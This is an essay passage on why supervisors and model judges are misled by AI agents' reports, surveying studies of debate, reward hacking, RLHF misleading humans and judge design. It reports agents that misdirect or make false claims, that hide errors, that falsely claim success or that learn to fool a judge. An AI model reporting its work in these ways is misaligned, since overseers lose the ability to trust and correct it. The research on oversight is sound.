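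A model judge labelled each agent three times, and the majority label was used. The judge first looked only at what the agent had read, done and written. If it found misdirection, it then read the agent's private reasoning and kept the label only if the agent had shown there that the reason it gave was not the real one. People reviewed every case labelled as a false claim or misdirection, although Taraz and colleagues say they probably missed some cases. The test for misdirection is stricter than the definition of a leading report, which does not depend on what the agent knew. The count of 66 also leaves out agents that misdirected in one message and made a false claim in another.

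An instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf made little difference. Among 100 agents, 30 made false claims with the instruction and 28 without it, while 34 misdirected with it and 38 without it. The comparison is small and the scenario was designed so that honesty had a downside, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work.

In a variant of the experiment, Alice's agent could accept a meeting at 4 p.m., the only time Bob was free. In 8 of 10 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented that meeting as fixed and used it as a reason not to work with him. Agents whose employee didn't want to avoid Bob usually asked to move the meeting. The meeting was real in both cases, so we need the comparison to tell that "I'm busy at four" was an excuse.

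### Two hard cases

A leading report can lead to the truth, as it does in version A. Taraz and colleagues define deception as systematically trying to make somebody believe something false, so the report in version A is not deceptive by their definition. It is still leading, because *L* is 0.3 there too.

She has still lost the chance to decide how much to rely on a guess. If she had known the agent was guessing, she could have opened the error message, which in version A reads "folder not found", and confirmed the cause before undoing a colleague's work. She will also have no reason to trust the agent's next guess any less.

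In the other hard case, a neutral report leaves a false impression. The agent sends the neutral account word for word, but the manager believes that computers fail only when somebody changes something. She decides that the change was to blame, and in version B she is wrong. The report is not leading by the measure above, since *L* is zero for the neutral account. Her false belief comes from a gap in her knowledge.

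The agent could have filled that gap by adding that backups also fail when a disk is full. Operations managers would normally know this, so a neutral account written for them can leave it out. But if this manager has already told the agent what she believes about computers, a neutral account written for her would include it, and a report without it would be leading. An evaluator therefore has to decide who the reader is before writing the neutral account.

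Both cases suggest that leading is unfair to the reader because it keeps her from judging accurately how strong the evidence is, even when she ends up with the right answer. But it does not make any of the agent's claims false, so the backup report is correct in both versions, even though the manager holds a false belief in version B.

An evaluator can write out the implied claim, "the 18:40 change caused the failure", and mark it separately from the claims the agent stated. Marking the whole report incorrect in version B would hide that the stated claims were true. The evaluator has to base the implied claim's mark on the facts, because *L* is the same in both versions.

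## Why the supervisor's verdict cannot settle correctness

It would be convenient to let the manager's verdict stand in for the facts. She knows the company's systems, she has read the report, and she has to live with the result. But there is a limit to what her verdict can establish, however careful she is:

1. The supervisor's verdict depends only on what she sees and what she already knew.
2. The report shapes what she sees, because she reads it first and then looks where it points.
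3. Two states of the world can look the same to her and still differ in the fact reported.
4. She therefore gives the same verdict in both, and in one of them it is wrong.

The failed backup is such a case. Suppose the agent writes that the 18:40 change caused the failure, which is true in version A (the misnamed folder) and false in version B (the full disk). Everything the manager reads and sees is the same in both versions, so she has no basis for giving different verdicts, and whichever verdict she gives will be wrong in one of them.

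The manager can decline to give a verdict, which may be wise, but the question stays open. Being stricter doesn't help either. Suppose managers in her position mark the claim correct with probability *v*. They see the same things in both versions, so *v* is the same in both. They are wrong with probability 1 − *v* in version A, where the claim is true, and *v* in version B, where it is false. These error rates always add up to 1, so a stricter manager makes fewer mistakes in version B but correspondingly more in version A.

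The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, but premise 2 helps explain why such cases come up. The manager looked at the list of changes because the report mentioned a change. If the agent had written that it hadn't read the error message, she might have read it herself, and the two versions might no longer have looked alike. The agent's wording therefore affects which possibilities its supervisor can tell apart.

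### The general form

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves the general version for any observer. Let *O*(*w*) be what the observer perceives when the state of the world is *w*. She cannot tell *w* from *w*′ when *O*(*w*) = *O*(*w*′). If she bases her verdict *V* only on what she perceives, then *V*(*w*) = *g*(*O*(*w*)) for some rule *g*. It follows that *V*(*w*) = *V*(*w*′) whenever she cannot tell *w* from *w*′ (Lemma 4), because *g* receives the same input in both cases.

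This is nearly a truism, but it applies widely, because *g* can be a hunch, a checklist or a large language model. A model judge that reads only the report has the same limit as the manager. Replacing it with a cleverer judge that reads the same text improves *g* but does not change *O*. The lemma does not establish how often real supervisors meet two situations that look alike but differ in something important. Only experiments on misled supervisors can measure that.

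Mahran's theory is mainly about tests of what AI models can do, and it assumes an observer without memory. That assumption doesn't matter here, because the manager's memories are also the same in both versions, so she cannot find her own blind spots by reflection. If she saw version A on Monday and version B on Friday, she would think she had seen the same thing twice, and she couldn't tell which of her verdicts to distrust.

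### Agents that learn from a partial view

The limit matters more when an agent learns from the verdicts, because training on human ratings rewards the agent for what the rater believes happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the consequences when the rater sees only part of what happened. Let *G*(*w*) be how good a course of events *w* really is for her, and *H*(*w*) how good she expects it to be, given what she saw. She overestimates it by *E*⁺ = max(0, *H* − *G*) or underestimates it by *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *H*).

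Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates its results more, on average, than the reference agent's, and they look better to her. It shows overjustification if she underestimates its results less, on average, but they are actually worse, so the agent has sacrificed performance to make a good impression.

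The paper's main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. With enough ratings, training then favours the agent whose results look best to her. If this agent isn't truly the best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best, the trained agent must show at least one of the two faults compared with the best one. By definition, *H* − *G* equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. The trained agent looks better on average (higher *H*) but performs worse (lower *G*), so its average *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ is higher. This requires a higher average *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

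In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, she can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks the agent is unlikely to hide errors, training teaches it to hide them. In another example, a successful installation prints nothing. If the person suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, training teaches it to print long logs that she would rather not read.

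These are small simulations with an artificial rater. They also leave out the agent's reports, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. As a further problem, Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's money and falsely tells that person it is growing. A report of success is a similar assurance, so a supervisor who relies on reports is probably worse off than the rater in their model.

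### Endorsement rates

A single verdict can be wrong, but one might hope that over many reports the endorsement rate still shows how accurate an agent is. Let *p* be the share of its reports that are correct, *s* the endorsement rate for correct reports, and *f* the false endorsement rate. The supervisor accepts a share *p*·*s* of all reports correctly and a share (1 − *p*)·*f* mistakenly, so her overall endorsement rate is

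*a* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*.

Suppose a plain agent has *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, and a persuasive agent has *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.8.

| Out of 100 reports | Plain agent | Persuasive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 |
| Correct and accepted | 45 | 38 |
| Incorrect and accepted | 30 | 48 |
| Accepted in total | 75 | 86 |

The supervisor accepts 86% of the persuasive agent's reports and 75% of the other agent's, even though the persuasive agent is less accurate. More than half of the persuasive agent's accepted reports are incorrect.

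Solving the equation for accuracy gives *p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), provided that *s* and *f* differ. To find *s* and *f*, somebody has to know which reports in at least a sample were correct. Without that knowledge, an endorsement rate of 75% is compatible with any accuracy. Every report could be false if the supervisor accepts 75% of false reports, or true if she accepts 75% of true ones. When correct and incorrect reports look the same to her, as with the backup, *s* equals *f* and the endorsement rate doesn't depend on accuracy.

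Endorsement rates rank two agents correctly if *s* and *f* are the same for both and *s* is larger than *f*, because the difference in *a* is then the difference in *p* multiplied by *s* − *f*. Two agents that write in the same style about the same kind of work might have roughly the same *s* and *f*, but they no longer do once one of them has learned to please the supervisor.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the votes of a weaker model judge. The judge read each problem and solution and voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers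 could see this only because they had a reference answer for every problem, which they used for measurement but not for training. From the reward alone, they would have seen steady improvement and could not have told when to stop training.

### The same fault in medicine

Suppose researchers test whether hand X-rays can predict which finger fractures will need surgery by checking each X-ray against whether the patient had surgery. But the surgeons looked at the same X-rays when deciding whether to operate. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* uses this example to explain incorporation bias, which makes a test look more accurate than it is because the test's result went into the diagnosis it is checked against. If the surgeons always did what the X-ray suggested, the X-ray would predict surgery perfectly even if half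 of the operations were unnecessary.

The supervisor reads the agent's report to reach her verdict, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the report is right. In the same way, a decision to operate based on an X-ray is weak evidence that the X-ray was right. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related fault, diagnostic review bias, in which a doctor who knows that a test was positive searches the other evidence harder for signs of disease. The manager did much the same when she went to the list of changes and found the one she had just read about.

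Medical reviewers routinely check for such problems. The QUADAS checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, reproduced in *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?*, includes a question on whether the reference diagnosis was independent of the test. Reviewers using its 2011 successor, QUADAS-2, rate the risk of bias in four areas. NICE, England's health-guidance body, reprints QUADAS-2 in its *Methodology checklist*. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (2022) recommends the tool for systematic reviews and lists the reference diagnosis as one of the four areas.

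The fault is common in some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* looked at 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, and in 10 of them the older test used for comparison was part of the reference diagnosis. The size of the resulting error is less certain. *Bias in the physical examination of patients with lumbar radiculopathy* cites a systematic review that found no significant effect from this bias. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* concludes that the bias may inflate accuracy "to an unknown degree" and that no statistical adjustment can undo it.

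The effect probably depends on how much other evidence goes into the diagnosis. Surgeons also have scans, the patient's history and a physical examination. The manager had the report, a list of changes, and a backup that would have succeeded in version B whatever she did.

### Checking for herself

The manager could investigate by opening the error message. It reads "folder not found" in version A, so if it reads "disk full" in version B, she will know which version she is in. She should do this when she can, but then she learns the answer from the error message, and her opinion of the report adds nothing.

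The supervisor can see more than the agent, but she can still misjudge its report. The error message can mislead her, as it misled the agent in the earlier example of a well-founded error. Evidence can also disappear. By the time she reads the report, the nightly clean-up has freed space on the disk, so she can no longer check how full it was.

Mahran proves that if an observer checks a source the agent controls against others it can't influence, the agent can mislead her only about differences that none of those other sources show. The manager's other sources were the list of changes and the next backup, and neither showed the difference between A and B. Looking at them more closely wouldn't have helped, but a record of free disk space would have.

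The supervisor also can't tell from her own verdicts how good her checks are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who checks a language model's claims round by round, and gives guarantees about the outcome. These guarantees depend on upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Whoever applies the method has to supply these limits, and the natural way to estimate the first is to try the check on claims already known to be false.

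### Letting a rival agent argue

If one agent can mislead the supervisor, a second might be able to expose it. Irving and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2018, called debate. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. A supervisor with one agent's report is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy, although in many of these experiments the advocate has to defend a wrong answer half of the time.

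*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges heard a single advocate, and stronger advocates won more agreement but made the judges less accurate. Debate has done better with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who assessed claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct after a debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one advocate.

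In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on unfamiliar scientific topics, in experiments with 507 people. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a single advocate. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Even among the most confident answers from people who had read debates, about a quarter were wrong.

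Language models gained less reliably as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares a fairer form of consultancy, in which the advocate defends its own answer, with debate, which adds a critic that agrees or disagrees with that answer. The study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, the critic cut the false endorsement rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as it did without the critic. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked answers much less often once the critic had given its opinion. Five pairings are too few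 to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic's opinion is another report that could be wrong if nobody checks it.

Debate also helped in the DeepMind experiment. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, the judge's votes matched the correct answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for training on the reference answers. But they had to limit the length of the critiques because the judge favoured long texts. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and won on almost all problems.

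People can also be swayed in this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers assigned them to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the side accusing an innocent suspect. They had kept only debates in which the tactics swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

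A rival agent helps the manager if it brings her evidence that distinguishes between the two versions, such as a record of disk space. If no such record exists, it can still point out that nobody checked the disk. That would lower her confidence to what the evidence supports, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. The rival also has to argue in earnest against the first agent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that both debaters will do this faithfully, and lists the assumption as a limitation. In all these experiments, the researchers could tell that debate helped some judges and misled others because they knew the right answers in advance.

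### Adding more supervisors

Averaging many people's judgments removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of accepting any false report from the persuasive agent. If 11 managers decide independently and take a majority vote, they accept a false report about 99% of the time. In Mahran's theory, another observer adds something only if she can tell apart two situations that none of the others can. Eleven managers who read the same report and the same list of changes can tell apart no more situations than one manager can.

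A model judge's verdict can be wrong, and adding more judges may barely help. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. After reading debates, human groups were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when confident members counted for more, only slightly better than the rate of about 61% for individuals in the same experiments. Among model judges, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help panels made up of copies of one model. This fits Mahran's condition, since different models may pick up different details in the same text,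 though none of them can detect a full disk that the text doesn't mention.

### Waiting for later events

Later events expose some false reports. When the user described by Yang and colleagues restarted his program and got the same errors, he knew at once that the agent's fix had failed. But later events can settle a claim only if they would differ depending on whether it is true. The next backup succeeds in both versions of the example. If the disk fills again three weeks later, the manager will see a new failure with a new list of recent changes, and may well blame one of those changes.

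Counting only the failures that the supervisor later discovers also overstates the agent's accuracy. She accepted 86 of the persuasive agent's 100 reports, and 48 of those 86 were incorrect. If a quarter of the 48 cause trouble that she notices and traces back to the report, she finds 12 mistakes and concludes that 74 of the accepted reports were correct, when only 38 were.

Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients get the examination that would confirm a diagnosis. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that patients who test positive are more likely to be examined. Researchers who leave out the unexamined patients then overestimate how well the test detects disease and underestimate how well it clears healthy people. A supervisor mostly acts on the reports she believes, so later events rarely test the ones she rejected. If she dismisses a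 true warning and the danger passes by luck, the warning may never come up again.

Even when the truth emerges, it may be too late to save the colleague's work or, if the verdict was used in training, to keep the agent from being rewarded.

### Questioning the agent again

The manager could ask the agent a neutral question such as "Did you look at the disk?" If the agent honestly answers "no", she learns that the claim was weakly supported, but she still can't tell whether the disk was full, because the agent doesn't know either.

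An accusing question is less useful, because agents often back down even when they are right. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks. In each task, the agent's work was correct, but a person or something in the agent's files wrongly blamed it for a later problem. The agent could find evidence in its files that supported the work, but it could not get the facts that would refute the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. Mao and colleagues then replayed a fixed set of events to check whether the work still functioned.

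| Model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, a team leader blamed a security certificate that was correctly installed on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections, then removed it anyway. Stronger models often did damage this way, after finding evidence that supported their work. A model judge decided whether an agent had accepted the blame, and it agreed with experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked. The damage figures come from the replays and don't depend on the judge.

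For two of the models, instructing the agent not to undo verified work without new, checkable evidence cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%.

A supervisor therefore learns little when GPT-5.6 Sol withdraws a claim under accusation, unless it withdraws false claims much more often than true ones. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, so their results don't show whether it does. If the manager wrongly told the backup agent in version A that the change was harmless, the agent might well agree and put the misspelled folder name back.

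### Claims about her own wishes

The supervisor's word does settle claims of one kind, those about what she wants. If the agent writes, "You would rather have a short summary than the full log," and she sincerely agrees, the claim is true.

Lang and colleagues restate a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that makes this precise for someone who sees everything that happens. Suppose she compares two courses of events and chooses *w* over *w*′ with probability

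σ(β(*G*(*w*) − *G*(*w*′))),

where β is a positive number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference in value into a probability. She usually picks what she values more, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so her choices reveal how much better or worse each outcome is for her. They leave open only a constant added to every value, which affects no decision.

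The exception is narrow because the theorem applies only if she sees the outcomes. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her ratings of the logs can't show whether she minds the suppression, though she could say so if asked. She is also the authority only on what she wants, not on whether she got it. The manager can confirm that she wants nightly backups, but her saying that last night's files are on the disk doesn't make it true.

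## How often people and model judges are misled

To measure how often supervisors are misled, researchers have compared their verdicts with answer keys, databases, planted errors and the state of a machine after an agent has worked on it. People in these studies accepted between about 25% and 70% of the wrong answers they saw. Model judges that read only the agent's account sometimes did little better than chance.

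### Judging against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model to win approval affects people's verdicts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training on human ratings. The models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024, so the exact rates don't describe current models.

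In the reading task, 35 people saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The answer key came from three to five other people who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for it, 34 on average.

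Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, one substitute imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the students typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

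| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False endorsement rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, imitated Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

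The models hardly became more accurate. After the first kind of training, readers were wrong more than half the time.

The false endorsement rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since the reading questions had just two options, the model gave the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed. Before training, the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, and some of its incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a student tried.

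Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The students didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

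The three-minute limit matters a great deal, though. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read one of the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. The readers could look up a quotation but couldn't read the whole passage, so they had to rely on the argument. The experiment therefore shows how training for approval affects people who can check only a little. Many, but not all, supervisors of agents are in this position.

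Better presentation might help people who are short of time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants had trouble with a browser agent's log, tested this in two further studies of 12 people each. In the last one, employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely, including to redo the task. They saw the ordinary log with screenshots for every answer. For half of the answers, the researchers added a list of the task's requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log.

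With the new display, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary log. Their accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 right verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a false endorsement rate of 46%, so both extra right verdicts came from accepting correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary log. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

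The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand but followed the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green check mark. Participants then saw the agent's mistake twice, and the second time it looked as if somebody had checked it.

People in the middle study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. But a reasonable approach can still go wrong at one step. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

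### Specialists and a challenger

Expert knowledge alone doesn't solve the problem. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists to check claims in research reports that AI agents had compiled from the scientific literature. Each specialist had published peer-reviewed work in the field, had proposed the questions for the reports, and had picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They decided whether the scientific literature as a whole, not just what the agent had read, supported each claim. "Supported" here is therefore closer to "true" than to "supported" as used for the backup report.

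A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the unsupported ones by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. For the supported ones, they chose narrow claims and checked them against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but without help they got only 60.8% right.

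The specialists' score is worse than it sounds, because about four in five of the test claims were unsupported and marking every claim unsupported without reading it would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many claims they should have rejected. If every mistake on an unsupported claim meant accepting it, their false endorsement rate was at least 24%, and it was 49% if they made no mistakes on the supported claims.

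Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists a different job, which they call auditing:

1. An agent checks the same claims and gives its own verdicts, with evidence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the recorded one, a specialist compares the evidence on both sides.
3. The specialist changes the recorded verdict only if the agent's evidence is stronger.
4. The process repeats with a stronger agent.

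Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The specialists and the agents reached the last figure together, and some of the gain may have come from looking a second time.

In the first audit, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the test claims. Specialists who had been wrong accepted the agent's correct verdict in four cases out of five, and those who had been right held firm against its wrong verdict in about five cases out of six. The agent talked specialists out of a correct verdict on only 2.8% of all test claims.

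On another 11.2% of the claims, both were wrong, and the specialists corrected none of these errors. The procedure covers only disagreements, so a shared mistake goes uncorrected until a stronger agent challenges it. If the operations manager and a second agent both blamed the 18:40 change for the failed backup, this kind of audit would not review their verdict.

### Model judges that read the agent's account

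In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how well model judges notice that an agent has claimed success after failing. The logs came from simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After each conversation, a program compared the database with the state the task required, so an agent that announced a refund had succeeded only if the database recorded it. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they claimed success. Advani identified these claims by their wording, and a person who checked 200 failures agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

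Five language models then judged about 300 of the logs. Advani scored the models with AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge thinks a randomly chosen false success is more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 on the complete logs. When Advani deleted the agent's closing message (its final report), Claude's score rose to 0.640, the highest in the study. Three of the other four judges also did better without the message, although two improved only slightly. Claude reached only 0.632 when it had both the complete log and the full specification of the agent's task.

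To test the effect of wording more directly, Advani took a small set of conversations in which the agent had admitted failure and had a language model rewrite the final message to confidently claim success, without changing the agent's actions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 logs.

A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognize words and phrases that tend to accompany false success, did better than any of the judges. When each method could flag 10% of the conversations for a person to review, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on those from the shop, or the reverse. It had learned how agents in a particular setting write when they have failed, and did not check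 whether the refund existed.

Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on a second set of tasks, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions. This score is weak evidence about whether the judges were misled, because every agent in that test had failed and the agents differed only in whether they admitted it. A judge who correctly answered each time that the task was unfinished would have scored 0.5. The customer-service result is better evidence, though it comes from a single-author workshop paper and all five judges are now old models.

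A judge that sees even less can be more badly wrong. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to find out whether anyone in a simulated company had created a certain page of internal documentation on a given date. The agent answered that nobody had, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, saw the question and the agent's written answer and scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", a search the judge had no way to confirm.

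GroundEval is a program that scores agents without a model judge. For questions like this one, it has the right answer and a list of the places an agent should search before saying that something doesn't exist. It compares the list with a record of what the agent opened. It scored the answer 0, and the overall score was 0.191 after partial credit for the search. Flynt offers this comparison with judges as a single worked example, so it shows that judges can fail this way but not how often they do.

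Readers who see only an agent's text can also fail to recognise a true claim. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time, without shortcuts. Agents often promised to do this, but their action logs showed that they then processed all the files in one batch. Nine people who saw only the agents' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had kept its promise, and they agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance. Model judges identified 40% of them.

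Shin argues that no reader could detect such a broken promise from the text alone. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that, like Mahran's lemma, limits readers to the information in what they see. But the theorem doesn't show that the text contains no clues. An agent that skips files may reveal this by getting their contents wrong.

### Judges that inspect the machine

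These judges all depended on what the agent wrote or on a log of what it did. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with one that could look at the machine. The first judge read the task, the full log of the agent's actions and its final message. The second saw none of this, but had read-only access to the files, accounts and settings the agent had left behind. Both used the same language model and definition of harm to decide whether the agent had done something harmful, such as stealing a password or destroying a document.

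The researchers established the truth for two of the three test environments by inspecting the machine with their own tools. For the third, a set of desktop tasks called OS-Harm, they used labels from people who had read the logs.

| Environment | Harmful episodes | Caught by reading the log | Caught by inspecting the machine | Caught by at least one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and commands | 44 | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) |
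| Web browser | 22 | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) |
| Desktop tasks (OS-Harm) | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) |
| All | 127 | 76 (60%) | 99 (78%) | 109 (86%) |

The gap was largest in the browser. In one episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The log shows that the agent saved a card, which looks harmless, but the browser's stored data shows that the user's own card is gone.

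Inspecting the machine has weaknesses too. The judge that read the log caught ten harms that were missed by the judge that inspected the machine. In eight of them, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. On the desktop tasks, the judge that inspected the machine also raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless episodes, compared with 6 for the judge that read the log. Some of these alarms may have flagged real harms that the people who labelled the logs couldn't see, but the study can't show whether they did.

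A single judge with both the log and access to the machine missed more harms than the judge that only inspected the machine. On the desktop tasks it took about half as many steps, an average of 12.6 compared with 24.1, so having the log seems to have made it inspect the machine less. Setia and colleagues suggest using two separate judges and treating an episode as harmful if either one judges it harmful.

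They also tested whether the agent's own account misled the judge that read the log. They kept the agent's action and its result the same and varied what the task asked the agent to write. More self-justifying commentary made no clear difference. When the task also presented the action as authorised, the judge caught only one of the six harms instead of four, but there were so few runs that this could be chance. The judge that inspected the machine caught all six each time.

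The study measures harm rather than false reporting, and an agent can accurately describe a harmful action. The data also has gaps, particularly in the browser, where the comparison covers only 49 of 75 episodes because at least one judge gave no verdict on the others. The result still matters for judging reports, because many of the claims in reports are about the state of a machine. For example, a judge that can open the backup folder doesn't need to trust an agent's statement that the files are there.

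### When verdicts hold up

Judges do well when the agent is candid. In Advani's customer-service logs, judges comparing an admitted failure with a false claim of success rated the admitted failure as more likely to have failed in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. Both agents had failed, so the judges were mostly responding to the admission. In the Truthgate study, a model judge that read candid reports caught every cheat. But a supervisor who has only the report can't tell whether the agent is being candid, so she can't use a high success rate on candid reports to decide how far to trust her judgment of the next report.

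Extra time helps if there is evidence to find. In the reading task, the answer was in the passage, and the people who wrote the answer key had the same passages as the readers with three minutes. The specialists who checked research reports had a harder job because the evidence was scattered across the literature. Huang and colleagues report over 400 hours of expert work on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. The first round took most of this time, yet the specialists still did badly in it. The manager could not find out whether the disk had been full by spending more time on her report.

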